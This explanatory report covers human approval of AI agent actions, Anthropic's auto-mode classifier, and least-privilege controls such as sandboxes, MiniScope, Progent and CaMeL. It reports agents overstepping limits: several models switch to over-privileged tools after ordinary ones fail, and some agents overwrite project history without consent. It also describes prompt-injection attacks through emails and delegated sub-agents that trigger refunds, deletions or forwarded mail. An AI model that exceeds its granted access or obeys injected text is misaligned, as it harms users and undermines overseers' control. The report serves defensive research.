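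Yan also tested two ways of asking people for approval less often, and neither made them more careful. In one group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. In another group, people wrote their own standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. People in every group reported a high sense of control.

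### What people do with real prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. But a high approval rate doesn't by itself show careless review, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous.

Anthropic contrasts approval of single actions with approval of plans, 39% of which users reject. Users evidently read some of what an agent shows them. But they may reject a plan just because they would rather do the job another way, so the 39% is a better measure of how much they engage than of how well they detect danger.

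Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule to allow certain shell commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run nearly anything. About 62% had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

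Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people's decisions depend on an action's risk and scope, whether it fits the task and where the agent is running, and that time pressure affects how closely people look. The researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because those approvals may only reflect fatigue.

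Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. In a code review, developers see a finished change and can return to it later, whereas at an approval prompt they have to predict what an action will do before it happens, and the action may leave no trace in the code.

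Knowing about the danger didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they heard of and how freely they approved actions. These are people's own accounts of their habits, and approving a familiar command without a close look can be sensible. Still, the survey gives little reason to expect warnings or training about incidents to be enough.

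### Automatic approval

Auto mode began as an optional research preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents it as a middle path between skipping permission checks entirely and asking about every file change and command, which prevents users from starting a large task and walking away.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code can read and search files without review, because that changes nothing, and it can edit files inside the project folder, where the user can inspect and undo the edits. The user's narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, still apply, but auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to allow any code to run. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. It checks whether an action is destructive, is irreversible or reaches outside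 the user's environment, and whether the user authorised it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If there is no user to ask, it stops.

The person called back is in the position Bainbridge described. They may have been away for an hour, and they have to work out quickly what the agent has been trying to do, in a case the automatic system couldn't settle.

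Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

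This is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Nobody assigned users to a mode at random. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so people who followed that advice would have had more opportunities to cause serious harm. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage for auto mode would fall even if the mode were no safer. The grades also come from a model, which may have misread what a user wanted.

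The classifier did worse in an earlier test on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 overeager actions from its employees' sessions. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier caught 83% of them. The higher rate of 89% in the later experiment doesn't show that auto mode improved, because the two tests contained different kinds of danger. The experiment used clearly dangerous commands inserted into the session, whereas the 52 actions were an agent's real attempts to solve its user's problem. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, for instance by taking "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

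The sample of 52 is also small, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also can't show whether people would have done better, because its actions were selected partly by whether employees had refused them. Anthropic called the 17% miss rate "the honest number" and wrote that a user who carefully checks every action would arguably be less safe after switching.

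In the August announcement, Anthropic claims that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure tested, but only the tester experiment and the session comparison included manual review. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. None of Trajectory Labs' 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with no permission checks, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the models' own resistance accounts for most of that result.

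Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Enterprise customers could still choose, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week. The published data cover only Claude Code, so the classifier's performance in the other apps is less certain.

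Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI on his blog, accepted in August that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection.

### Designing oversight around the person

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi conclude instead from approval fatigue that developers should take the needs of an agent's human supervisor as seriously as the agent's capabilities. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise automated systems for long periods lose the attention and skill that supervision requires.

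This combines a short-term effect with a long-term one. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session supports the short-term effect. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for the long-term effect, a lasting loss of skill, comes mainly from research into other uses of AI, such as essay writing and colonoscopy. That research makes the effect plausible for people who supervise agents, but nobody has yet shown how large it is.

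They also warn of a feedback loop. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The model then becomes harder to supervise, though nobody intended it.

The proposed remedies cover both the software and the workplace. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, or ask users to record their own view before showing its recommendation. An employer could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and make sure the person approving the work doesn't benefit from approving it. At the shop, a clerk with no target for closed tickets might review the day's refunds in two batches, with each customer's email beside the amount.

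Another proposal is to plant known errors, called canaries, and see whether the reviewer catches them. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a canary test with one canary per person. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. Mitchell and colleagues want to use canaries to measure attention, which may avoid that problem if the canaries are rare. They acknowledge that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance.

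Passi and Singh reach similar conclusions in *The Oversight Fallacy*, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026. They argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know what the agent can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. Developers tend to provide a way to intervene but neglect these conditions, partly because adding another prompt takes less work than giving users a clear record of the agent's actions. Without these conditions, a person risks becoming a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing. This would happen to the shop's manager after approving a $38 refund to the wrong customer.

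Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory also found an error that checks on single actions would probably miss. An agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its answer fell within the accepted range, but it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to be close to the average. Each step was harmless, so neither a person nor a classifier looking for dangerous commands would have had reason to block any of them. The researchers found the error only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer.

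Neither work tests its remedies on people supervising agents, but there is some early evidence that better approval prompts help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared a display that explains an action's consequence with a log containing the same evidence. People using the display made fewer unsafe approvals and decided faster, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect code changes line by line were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

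Anthropic and Mitchell et al. reach different conclusions, but both reject a constant stream of approval prompts and want people to focus on the decisions that matter most. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and Mitchell et al. include automated checks among their remedies.

Mitchell and colleagues would have software verify things that don't require judgement, as a supplement to human review. Auto mode replaces most of the human review and has to judge whether a user's words amount to consent. Most of its known mistakes on real actions were in that judgement. On current evidence, a classifier is a better check on obviously dangerous commands than a busy person clicking through prompts. There is no comparable evidence that it is better than a person who has time to consider a few well-explained decisions a day.

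Neither approach changes what an agent could do if the check failed, and the shop's login would still permit a $5,000 refund. Willison responded to the August announcement by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

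## What least privilege requires of an agent

Least privilege reduces an agent's permissions, which stay the same when a person only approves or refuses its actions. If the kitchenware shop's agent can refund only the cracked teapot, and only up to $38, a careless approval by the manager can't cost the shop more than $38.

### The rule from 1975

The best-known statement of least privilege is in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial on computers that many people share. Under this principle, one of eight design principles in the paper, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

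The main reason for least privilege is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of privileged programs that can affect one another, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely and leaves investigators with fewer programs to check after a suspected misuse.

Two other principles support least privilege. Under "fail-safe defaults", the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a rule usually blocks somebody's work, so people notice it quickly. A mistake in a list of forbidden things leaves access open and may go unnoticed. Under "complete mediation", the system checks every access to every object.

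In Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, a reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, and a boarding clerk can also print the passenger list for certain flights. The airline knows what each job involves, so it can settle the permissions before anyone starts work. Ordinary programs are similar. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an analyst can read a phone app's code to see whether the app needs the permissions it requests.

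Organisations didn't always follow the rule of least privilege even when they could. In 1975, many of the most widely used commercial batch-processing systems had nothing to stop a determined user from reading everything stored on them.

### Why agents are a harder case

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with "service accounts", the accounts that companies have long given to software. A service account runs a stable program on resources that its owner chose beforehand, whereas an agent's choice of tools depends partly on outside text, such as a customer's email.

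The access an agent needs can also change during a task. If the customer with the cracked teapot writes back to say that a milk jug from another order was broken too, the agent needs access to that order as well, which nobody could have known when it opened the first email.

The set of tools may grow as well. Connecting a payment tool to an agent approved only to read a calendar greatly increases what the agent can do, without changing its code. Surapani and colleagues therefore want a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool. Microsoft describes a common way for permissions to expand. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because it only has to find problems. Later, the team wants the agent to fix them too, so the team adds more write access than the fixes require and rarely revisits the decision.

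The problem is worse when an agent inherits a person's access. An employer gives a manager enough access for a whole job and relies on the manager's judgement, and perhaps fear of dismissal, to prevent misuse. The shop's agent needs only a tiny part of that access for a few minutes at a time, but the manager's login gives it all of it.

### Narrowing access at five levels

Surapani and colleagues say that least privilege for agents has to cover five things: the tools an agent can see, the calls it can make at each step, the arguments it can give them, the data it gets back, and the authority it passes to other agents. The shop could restrict all five when it handles the teapot email. (The rules and numbers here and in the next part are invented.)

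**Tools.** When a customer emails to ask where a parcel is, the harness gives the model only the tools for looking up an order and sending a reply. It adds the refund tool when a customer reports damage or a missing item.

The refund tool is now available, but the harness blocks calls to it until the agent has looked up the order and found that the parcel arrived. Instructions hidden in an email therefore can't trigger a refund before the agent has looked up an order.

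**Arguments** are the details an agent fills in when it calls a tool. The payment system accepts only a refund of up to $38 on order 4417, sent to the card that paid for it. If the shop had restricted only tools and calls, the agent could still have refunded $5,000 in a call it was allowed to make.

Least privilege covers the data an agent receives. An order tool, for example, returns the item, price and delivery date, but leaves out the customer's address, phone number and earlier purchases. If the model never receives the address, the agent can't put it in a reply to the wrong person.

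**Delegation.** Suppose the agent asks a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of its work, to judge from the customer's photo whether the teapot is cracked. The sub-agent needs the photo but doesn't need access to orders or money.

Surapani and colleagues describe how delegation can go wrong. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user only authorised reading. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. Security researchers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without authority gets an authorised program to act for them.

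### How much the shop could lose

Suppose the shop's payment account holds $60,000 and 900 orders are recent enough to refund. With the manager's login, the agent can refund any amount on any order, so it could pay out the full $60,000.

The payment system could enforce the $50 limit that the shop had only written in the agent's instructions. This would make the loss slower and easier to notice, but 1,200 refunds of $50 could still empty the account. If the system also allowed only one refund per order, the maximum loss would fall to 900 × $50, or $45,000.

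A credential for a single order makes a much bigger difference. For each complaint, a small program outside the model checks that the sender's email address matches the one on the order. If they match, the program issues a credential that can refund that order once, up to the price paid, and it sends any refund over $50 to the manager. For the teapot, the limit is $38. The check would also prevent the mix-up between two customers with the same surname, if they use different email addresses.

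Unused credentials can still pile up. Suppose the program issues ten a day, worth $40 each on average, and three of the ten customers each day choose a replacement instead of a refund. After 30 days there are 90 unused credentials worth $3,600, in addition to the $38 for the teapot. If each credential expires after 15 minutes and the agent handles one complaint at a time, only the $38 is at risk.

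| What the payment system enforces | Most the agent could pay out |
|---|---|
| Manager's login with no further limit | $60,000 |
| $50 cap on each refund | $60,000 |
| $50 cap and one refund per order | $45,000 |
| One credential per order, no expiry | $3,638 after 30 days |
| One credential per order, 15-minute expiry | $38 |

These figures are maximums, and the expected loss would be far lower in every row. The $38 is the most the agent could pay out at any one moment, but if it wrongly refunded all ten complaints in a day, the shop would lose about $400. A customer who lies about a broken teapot would still get the money, because the agent needs the same permission to refund honest customers.

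The low ceiling also depends on the program that issues the credentials. If it granted every request, a prompt injection could make the agent request 900 credentials, and the worst case would rise back towards $45,000.

### OWASP's advice and who has to follow it

In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This edition was the first to compare the experts' ranking with a large collection of real incidents. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, said the ranking and the incidents agreed most clearly on excessive agency.

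That agreement is useful but limited evidence. Prompt injection, which the experts ranked first, wouldn't have made the top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so few successful attacks become public. Incident counts also don't show how many incidents narrower permissions would have stopped.

The 2025 edition of OWASP's guidance describes an assistant that summarises a user's email through an extension that can also send messages. A prompt injection makes the assistant forward sensitive mail to an attacker. The developer could use an extension that only reads mail, log in with read-only permission, or make the user press "send" on every message. The first two remove the agent's ability to send anything, while the third keeps it and relies on the user to read each draft.

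OWASP also recommends replacing open-ended tools with specific ones. An agent that only has to save a file should have a tool for saving files, not one that can run any command. Downstream systems, such as the shop's payment system, should decide whether each request is allowed. OWASP recommends limiting the number of actions to reduce damage and gain time to notice it, not to prevent it. If the shop allowed at most 20 refunds a day under the $50 cap, the most it could lose in a day would be $1,000 instead of $60,000.

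Researchers, developers and governments now broadly support a stricter version of least privilege for agents. An agent should have only the access its current task and context require, and that access should change with the task. Any increase needs explicit authorisation, so the agent can't rely on broad permissions set at deployment.

Putting least privilege into practice requires several parties. The agent's developer has to tie permissions to the current task instead of the agent's permanent identity, and build in checks that run before each tool call. The organisation that deploys the agent has to fit those controls to its work, decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and avoid giving the agent wide access to the machine it runs on. A cloud platform has to supply isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks. Whoever controls the finished product should make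 sure the agent runs inside one of these environments.

These duties depend on one another. In the shop example, the developer can't know that $50 is the right limit for selling teapots, and the shop can't issue a credential limited to one order if the software it bought supports only a full login.

### Less agency for agents that nobody watches

Feng and co-authors treat agency and autonomy as separate choices. Safin and Balta argue in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) that a designer should still make them together. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances people have to correct its mistakes, so its designer should limit its agency to what the model can do reliably on its own.

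They grade agency in five levels. At the first, the model works only with text that someone gives it. At the second, it can use safe local tools, and at the third, it can read outside sources. At the fourth, it can make changes to outside systems that are easy to undo, such as drafts. At the fifth, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. The shop's agent is at the fifth level whenever it issues a refund.

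High agency can be acceptable if a person starts each step, for example by telling an agent to update an official record. High autonomy can be acceptable if the agent only reads, like one that scans new legislation all day and posts summaries to an internal dashboard. An agent that files contracts in official records without anyone's approval offers the most benefit of the three but is the hardest to justify.

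One of their methods for reducing agency is "write staging", in which the agent creates a provisional record and a separate step makes it final. The shop's agent could enter refunds as pending, and a clerk could release them at the end of the day. That would bring the agent down one level, but it would require someone to release the refunds. If the clerk released the whole batch without reading it, the shop would gain only a few hours in which someone might notice a mistake.

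Safin and Balta support their argument with two worked examples but measure error rates in neither. In one, a public body's agent sorts incoming documents and emails each to the responsible department. As the classifier became more accurate, its designers dropped human approval before sending and had an expert check only low-confidence cases. Safin and Balta count the emails as reversible because the recipient can correct a mistake. This is reasonable for a misdirected receipt, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a private document to the wrong department.

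They also expect stronger models to handle more agency without supervision, so the right balance will change over time. The basic argument holds wherever that balance is, because an agent's permissions limit the damage from an error that nobody catches before it takes effect.

### When nobody can list the permissions in advance

The shop can write narrow rules because it knows what a complaint usually involves, but people often give agents tasks they can't describe so exactly. A programmer who asks an agent to find out why a website is slow can't say which files, databases and services it will have to examine. With too few permissions, the agent fails or keeps asking for more, but granting enough to cover every possibility means that least privilege hardly restricts anything.

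Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, accept this criticism of fixed rules, because agents change their plans as they learn new facts and handwritten policies soon become inadequate. The permissions an agent needs can change even during small tasks. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a service that programmers use to track their work, and then to summarise the same issue. The agent no longer needs permission to write when it produces the summary.

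The usual response is to grant and withdraw permissions as the task proceeds. Microsoft recommends giving an agent a minimal basic role, with extra access that ends automatically when the work that needs it is done. Zhang and colleagues propose creating a new, short-lived agent for each task and giving it only the data the task needs. If releasing more data looks too risky, the system can ask the user to justify it explicitly.

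In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder considered planning for changes in access at least as important as setting the initial rules. They warned that letting running programs request those changes would make a system much more complicated. To find out whether a user could read a file, one would have to check the user's current access, then whether the user could change the file's permissions, then whether the user could change who was able to change them, and so on. Similarly, if an agent can request permissions, its potential access includes everything it could obtain by asking.

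So someone or something has to judge the requests well. If the user does it, the permission prompts return, and Surapani and colleagues warn that too many prompts lead people to grant broad approvals that the system remembers. A model could judge the requests, but it can misread the task, and an attacker's text may cause it to overestimate what the task needs. Fixed rules are more predictable, but somebody has to foresee what kinds of requests will come up. They would probably be enough for the shop's refunds, but not for the slow website.

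Withdrawing access is also awkward. A credential may expire mid-job or remain valid after the job ends, and Microsoft points out that temporary access with no expiry date becomes permanent in practice. Withdrawing a tool also doesn't remove what the model has already read with it. If the order tool returned a customer's address, the address stays in the prompt. The harness could clear the prompt before the next task, but Christodorescu and colleagues observe that the agent would then lose useful context too. If the harness keeps the old text, an attacker's instructions in it could influence which permissions the agent gets next.

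The objection shows that nobody can write an exact list of the permissions an open-ended task needs, but it is much weaker against limits on outcomes. The programmer can't predict which files the agent will need to investigate a slow website, but knows that the task doesn't require deleting the customer database or paying anyone. A spending limit also applies however the agent does the task. Such limits are best combined with a default of no access, because a list of forbidden actions allows whatever its writer forgot. Limits on outcomes can also miss harm that comes from a combination of permitted actions.

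How closely an organisation should try to match permissions to each step depends partly on the consequences of getting it wrong. Surapani and colleagues find that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate least privilege for agents. They want tests to count wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users, as well as attacks prevented.

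## How permission limits are enforced, and what they cost

The kitchenware shop's $50 rule isn't a permission limit as long as it appears only in the agent's instructions. The model usually follows it, but customers' emails, error messages and earlier tool results also affect what the model requests.

The shop's rule is a real limit only if it is enforced by software that runs after the model makes a request and before any money moves. That software receives the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a refund of $90 on order 4502, and checks whether the amount is over $50. Even if a persuasive email changes what the model requests, the software still checks the amount against the same limit.

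### How far an instruction goes

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often agents use more access than a task needs. They ran eleven models through 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three were ordinary tools, and three were more powerful ones that had wider access or bypassed a safeguard. For example, to change an employee's manager, an agent could go through the personnel system, with its checks and notifications, or write directly to the employee database. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged when an agent used a powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one left to try.

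Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of the scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did it in 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Failed tool calls made it much more likely. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in 5 scenarios, but it turned to one in 13 more after one ordinary tool had failed, and in another 35 after two had failed.

General safety training didn't reliably help. When the researchers trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at over-privileged choices worked better, though Qwen3-8B still made them in 27% of scenarios afterwards.

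Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models, with and without a written instruction to use the minimum permissions and to retry a failed tool before trying a stronger one. With the instruction, the share of scenarios in which the model used a powerful tool at any point fell from 16.0% to 4.8% for GPT-5.2, from 77.2% to 53.5% for Qwen3.5-397B, and from 87.3% to 69.1% for Kimi K2.5. It barely changed for Qwen3-8B.

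An instruction therefore takes little effort to write and is usually worth including, but even the GPT-5.2 result would not be good enough for a spending cap. These rates are higher than most users would see, since every ordinary tool failed on its first call. When nothing failed, two of the smaller Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 6% to 8% of scenarios. The agents had permission to use all six tools throughout, and software that withheld the three powerful ones would have brought every rate to zero.

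### Sandboxes

A sandbox enforces limits on files and network connections. The agent's developer usually writes the default policy, and the user or employer adjusts it. Suppose the shop's agent runs a small program to shrink customers' photos. The sandbox could let that program read one folder and write to another, with no network access. The operating system checks every attempt to open a file or a connection, whichever program makes it, so nobody has to predict which commands the model will generate.

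If the photo program tries to open the customer database, it gets an error. The harness passes the error to the model, which can try something else or ask the user to widen the sandbox.

A sandbox can't detect what a permitted connection is being used for. The refund tool has to connect to the payment company, and a $38 refund uses the same connection as a $5,000 one. Some systems partly solve this problem. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes one called ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser-using agent's web requests and links them to actions such as making a purchase. Someone has to specify which requests count as a purchase.

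Even a rule about files can fail, because a name may not lead to the file the rule's author intended. A system called ZTAC identifies the object a name refers to before allowing or denying access, then checks again when the object is used.

A sandbox does not restrict tools that run outside it. Surapani and colleagues cite research showing that servers that supply tools through the Model Context Protocol often have broad access to their host machine. AgentBound, another system in the survey, confines those servers as well.

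### Checking calls against existing permissions

A check on each tool call can enforce distinctions that a sandbox can't, but somebody has to supply the rules. Users need expertise to write them, and models make mistakes. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and online services such as Gmail and Slack. Instead of relying on users or a model, the program takes its rules from permissions that those services already publish.

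The permissions are called scopes and belong to OAuth, the standard behind the screens where a user lets one app into an account with another company. Each scope covers a fixed set of operations. MiniScope collects these sets from public documentation and arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. One scope ranks above another, and counts as more sensitive, if it covers all of the other's operations and more. Scope names don't reliably show which scope is broader. In Google Calendar, "events.readonly" sounds broader than "events.public.readonly", but it covers fewer operations.

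A request then goes through five steps.

1. The agent submits a plan that lists the operations it wants to carry out.
2. A solver works out the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan.
3. If the user hasn't already granted those scopes, MiniScope asks. The user can allow them once, for the session or always, or can refuse.
4. The agent receives a temporary token for the session. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials to itself.
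5. Before each call, a checker compares the operation with the granted scopes. It either attaches the real credentials and forwards the call, or returns an "insufficient permission" error.

The second step is harder than it looks, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy. Suppose, in an invented mail service, an agent has to read a message and label it. Scope A covers reading messages and listing contacts, B covers labelling and deleting, and C covers reading, labelling and archiving. The narrowest scopes for the two operations are A and B, which together cover four operations, including deletion. C alone covers three. MiniScope finds such answers by minimising

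Σ cost(*v*) · *x*(*v*)

over all scopes *v*, where *x*(*v*) is 1 if the solver selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(*v*) is the number of operations the scope covers. The selected scopes must cover every operation in the plan. Here A and B cost 2 + 2 = 4 and C costs 3, so the solver selects C.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the protection with a user who asks an agent to reply to an email about an event. The agent gets read-only access and opens the email, which tells it to delete the message after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope asks the user for full access to the mailbox. The user can notice that a reply doesn't require deleting anything, and refuse. MiniScope guarantees that the deletion won't happen without that permission, but it relies on the user to decide sensibly, and busy people often approve requests they should refuse.

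An agent that has been granted a scope can make any call within it, with any arguments. A Slack scope for sending messages typically lets the agent write to anyone in the workspace, and a scope for issuing refunds would allow a refund of $5,000 as well as one of $38. Zhu and colleagues chose this coarse level because finer permissions would mean more prompts.

MiniScope was tested on requests that a model generated from the real operations and scopes of ten services. It added 1% to 6% to the time a task took, not counting the wait for the user's answer. A task across several apps took 5.23 seconds with it and 4.91 without. With GPT-5 selecting the scopes in place of MiniScope's solver, the same kind of task took 20.5 seconds and cost about six cents more. GPT-5's selections covered 3% to 12% more operations than necessary, and the open model Qwen3 could select scopes covering more than twice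 as many as necessary.

MiniScope was also tested on three months of simulated requests to a Gmail agent. It showed a confirmation prompt for 18% to 60% of them, depending on the type of user. A simulated user who always chose "always allow" saw only the first few prompts, and by then the agent had every permission it would later use. No real people took part, and the tests didn't measure how many attacks MiniScope stopped.

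### Letting a model write the rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks a tool call's arguments as well as the tool's name, and it lets a model write the rules. For the cracked teapot, a rule could allow a refund only for order 4417 and only up to $38. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

The model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside, and may have to revise them later. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The list turns out to include summarizing recent messages and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs more tools.

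By then an attacker's text could have reached the model that revises the rules. Progent therefore doesn't trust the revision. Write *A*(*P*) for the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions by proof, checks whether the new policy *P′* allows only calls that the old one did:

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

If the model proposes a new policy that allows no extra calls, Progent applies it at once. If the new policy allows even one extra call, someone has to approve it, unless the owner has set Progent to accept or reject all such changes automatically. Without automatic acceptance, a misled model can remove permissions by itself but can't add any. The scheme's safety depends on the first set of rules, which the model writes from the user's request, and on whoever approves additions.

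On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests Progent automatically accepted every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user, and the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without it. Only 6% of the policy changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so a user who did review them would see fairly few prompts. With a careful human reviewer the attack rate fell to zero, but that result assumes the reviewer would never approve unrestricted money transfers.

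Those starting rates are high partly because the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. As models become harder to trick, the rules have fewer attacks left to stop. But the same rules would also catch an agent that does more than it was asked to or refunds the wrong order by mistake, and neither benchmark measures that.

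Most of the failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust stopped all of these attacks. Progent can't stop harm that uses only permitted calls, such as persuading an agent to book one legitimate hotel over another. Two attacks of that kind were left out of the AgentDojo test, so the 1.0% doesn't include them.

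When Progent blocks a call, it normally sends the agent an explanation and an instruction to try other tools or arguments. This lets the agent finish its task, but a blocked call is much like the failed calls that led Yang and colleagues' agents to use more powerful tools. Prompting the agent to try alternatives is safe only if the rules cover those tools too.

### Tracking where data came from

Progent's rule for the teapot would allow a $38 refund whether the amount came from the order database or from the customer's email. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks where the amount came from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) traces CaMeL's design to Simon Willison's proposal to split an agent between two models.

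The planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the emails or web pages the agent collects. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order. A second model reads the untrusted material and has no access to sensitive tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

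For a complaint at the shop, the program might fetch the email, have the second model extract the order number and whether the item arrived broken, look up the order, and refund the recorded price if the item was broken. An email that demanded refunds on twenty other orders couldn't add steps to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. It could still cause the second model to report that an intact teapot was cracked, and the program would then run the refund step it already contained. The shop's developer could add a policy that the amount must come from the order database and the money must go to the original card, and the interpreter would block any refund that violated it.

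The separation makes some tasks awkward, such as carrying out a to-do list that Alice sent by email. The planning model has to write the steps before the email is read, but the steps are in the email. Shi and colleagues also object that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design, whereas Progent sits between an existing agent and its tools.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL blocked nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to groups of agents that delegate work to one another, and tested five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The tests used no data policies, so CaMeL's separation of planning from reading produced the whole improvement.

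The same researchers also found that CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent doesn't automatically hold for a group. Their extended version sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, and no attack succeeded against it. Agents completed fewer tasks with it, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

### Making access something an agent has to budget for

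Sandboxes, call checks and data tracking leave the agent free to choose among the actions they permit. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite Yang and colleagues' finding about six of eleven agents as evidence that agents often choose badly. They want the agent to see how much access each option would require before it decides.

Under the proposal, an agent has a small set of permanent permissions and can temporarily borrow others, up to a limit its owner sets. Some combinations are always forbidden. Each borrowed permission uses units by the minute from a budget that slowly refills. In the example settings, permission to read uses 1 unit a minute, permission to write uses 3, and permission to change settings or other people's access uses 9. A multiplier raises these rates as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, and repeated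 requests raise them further.

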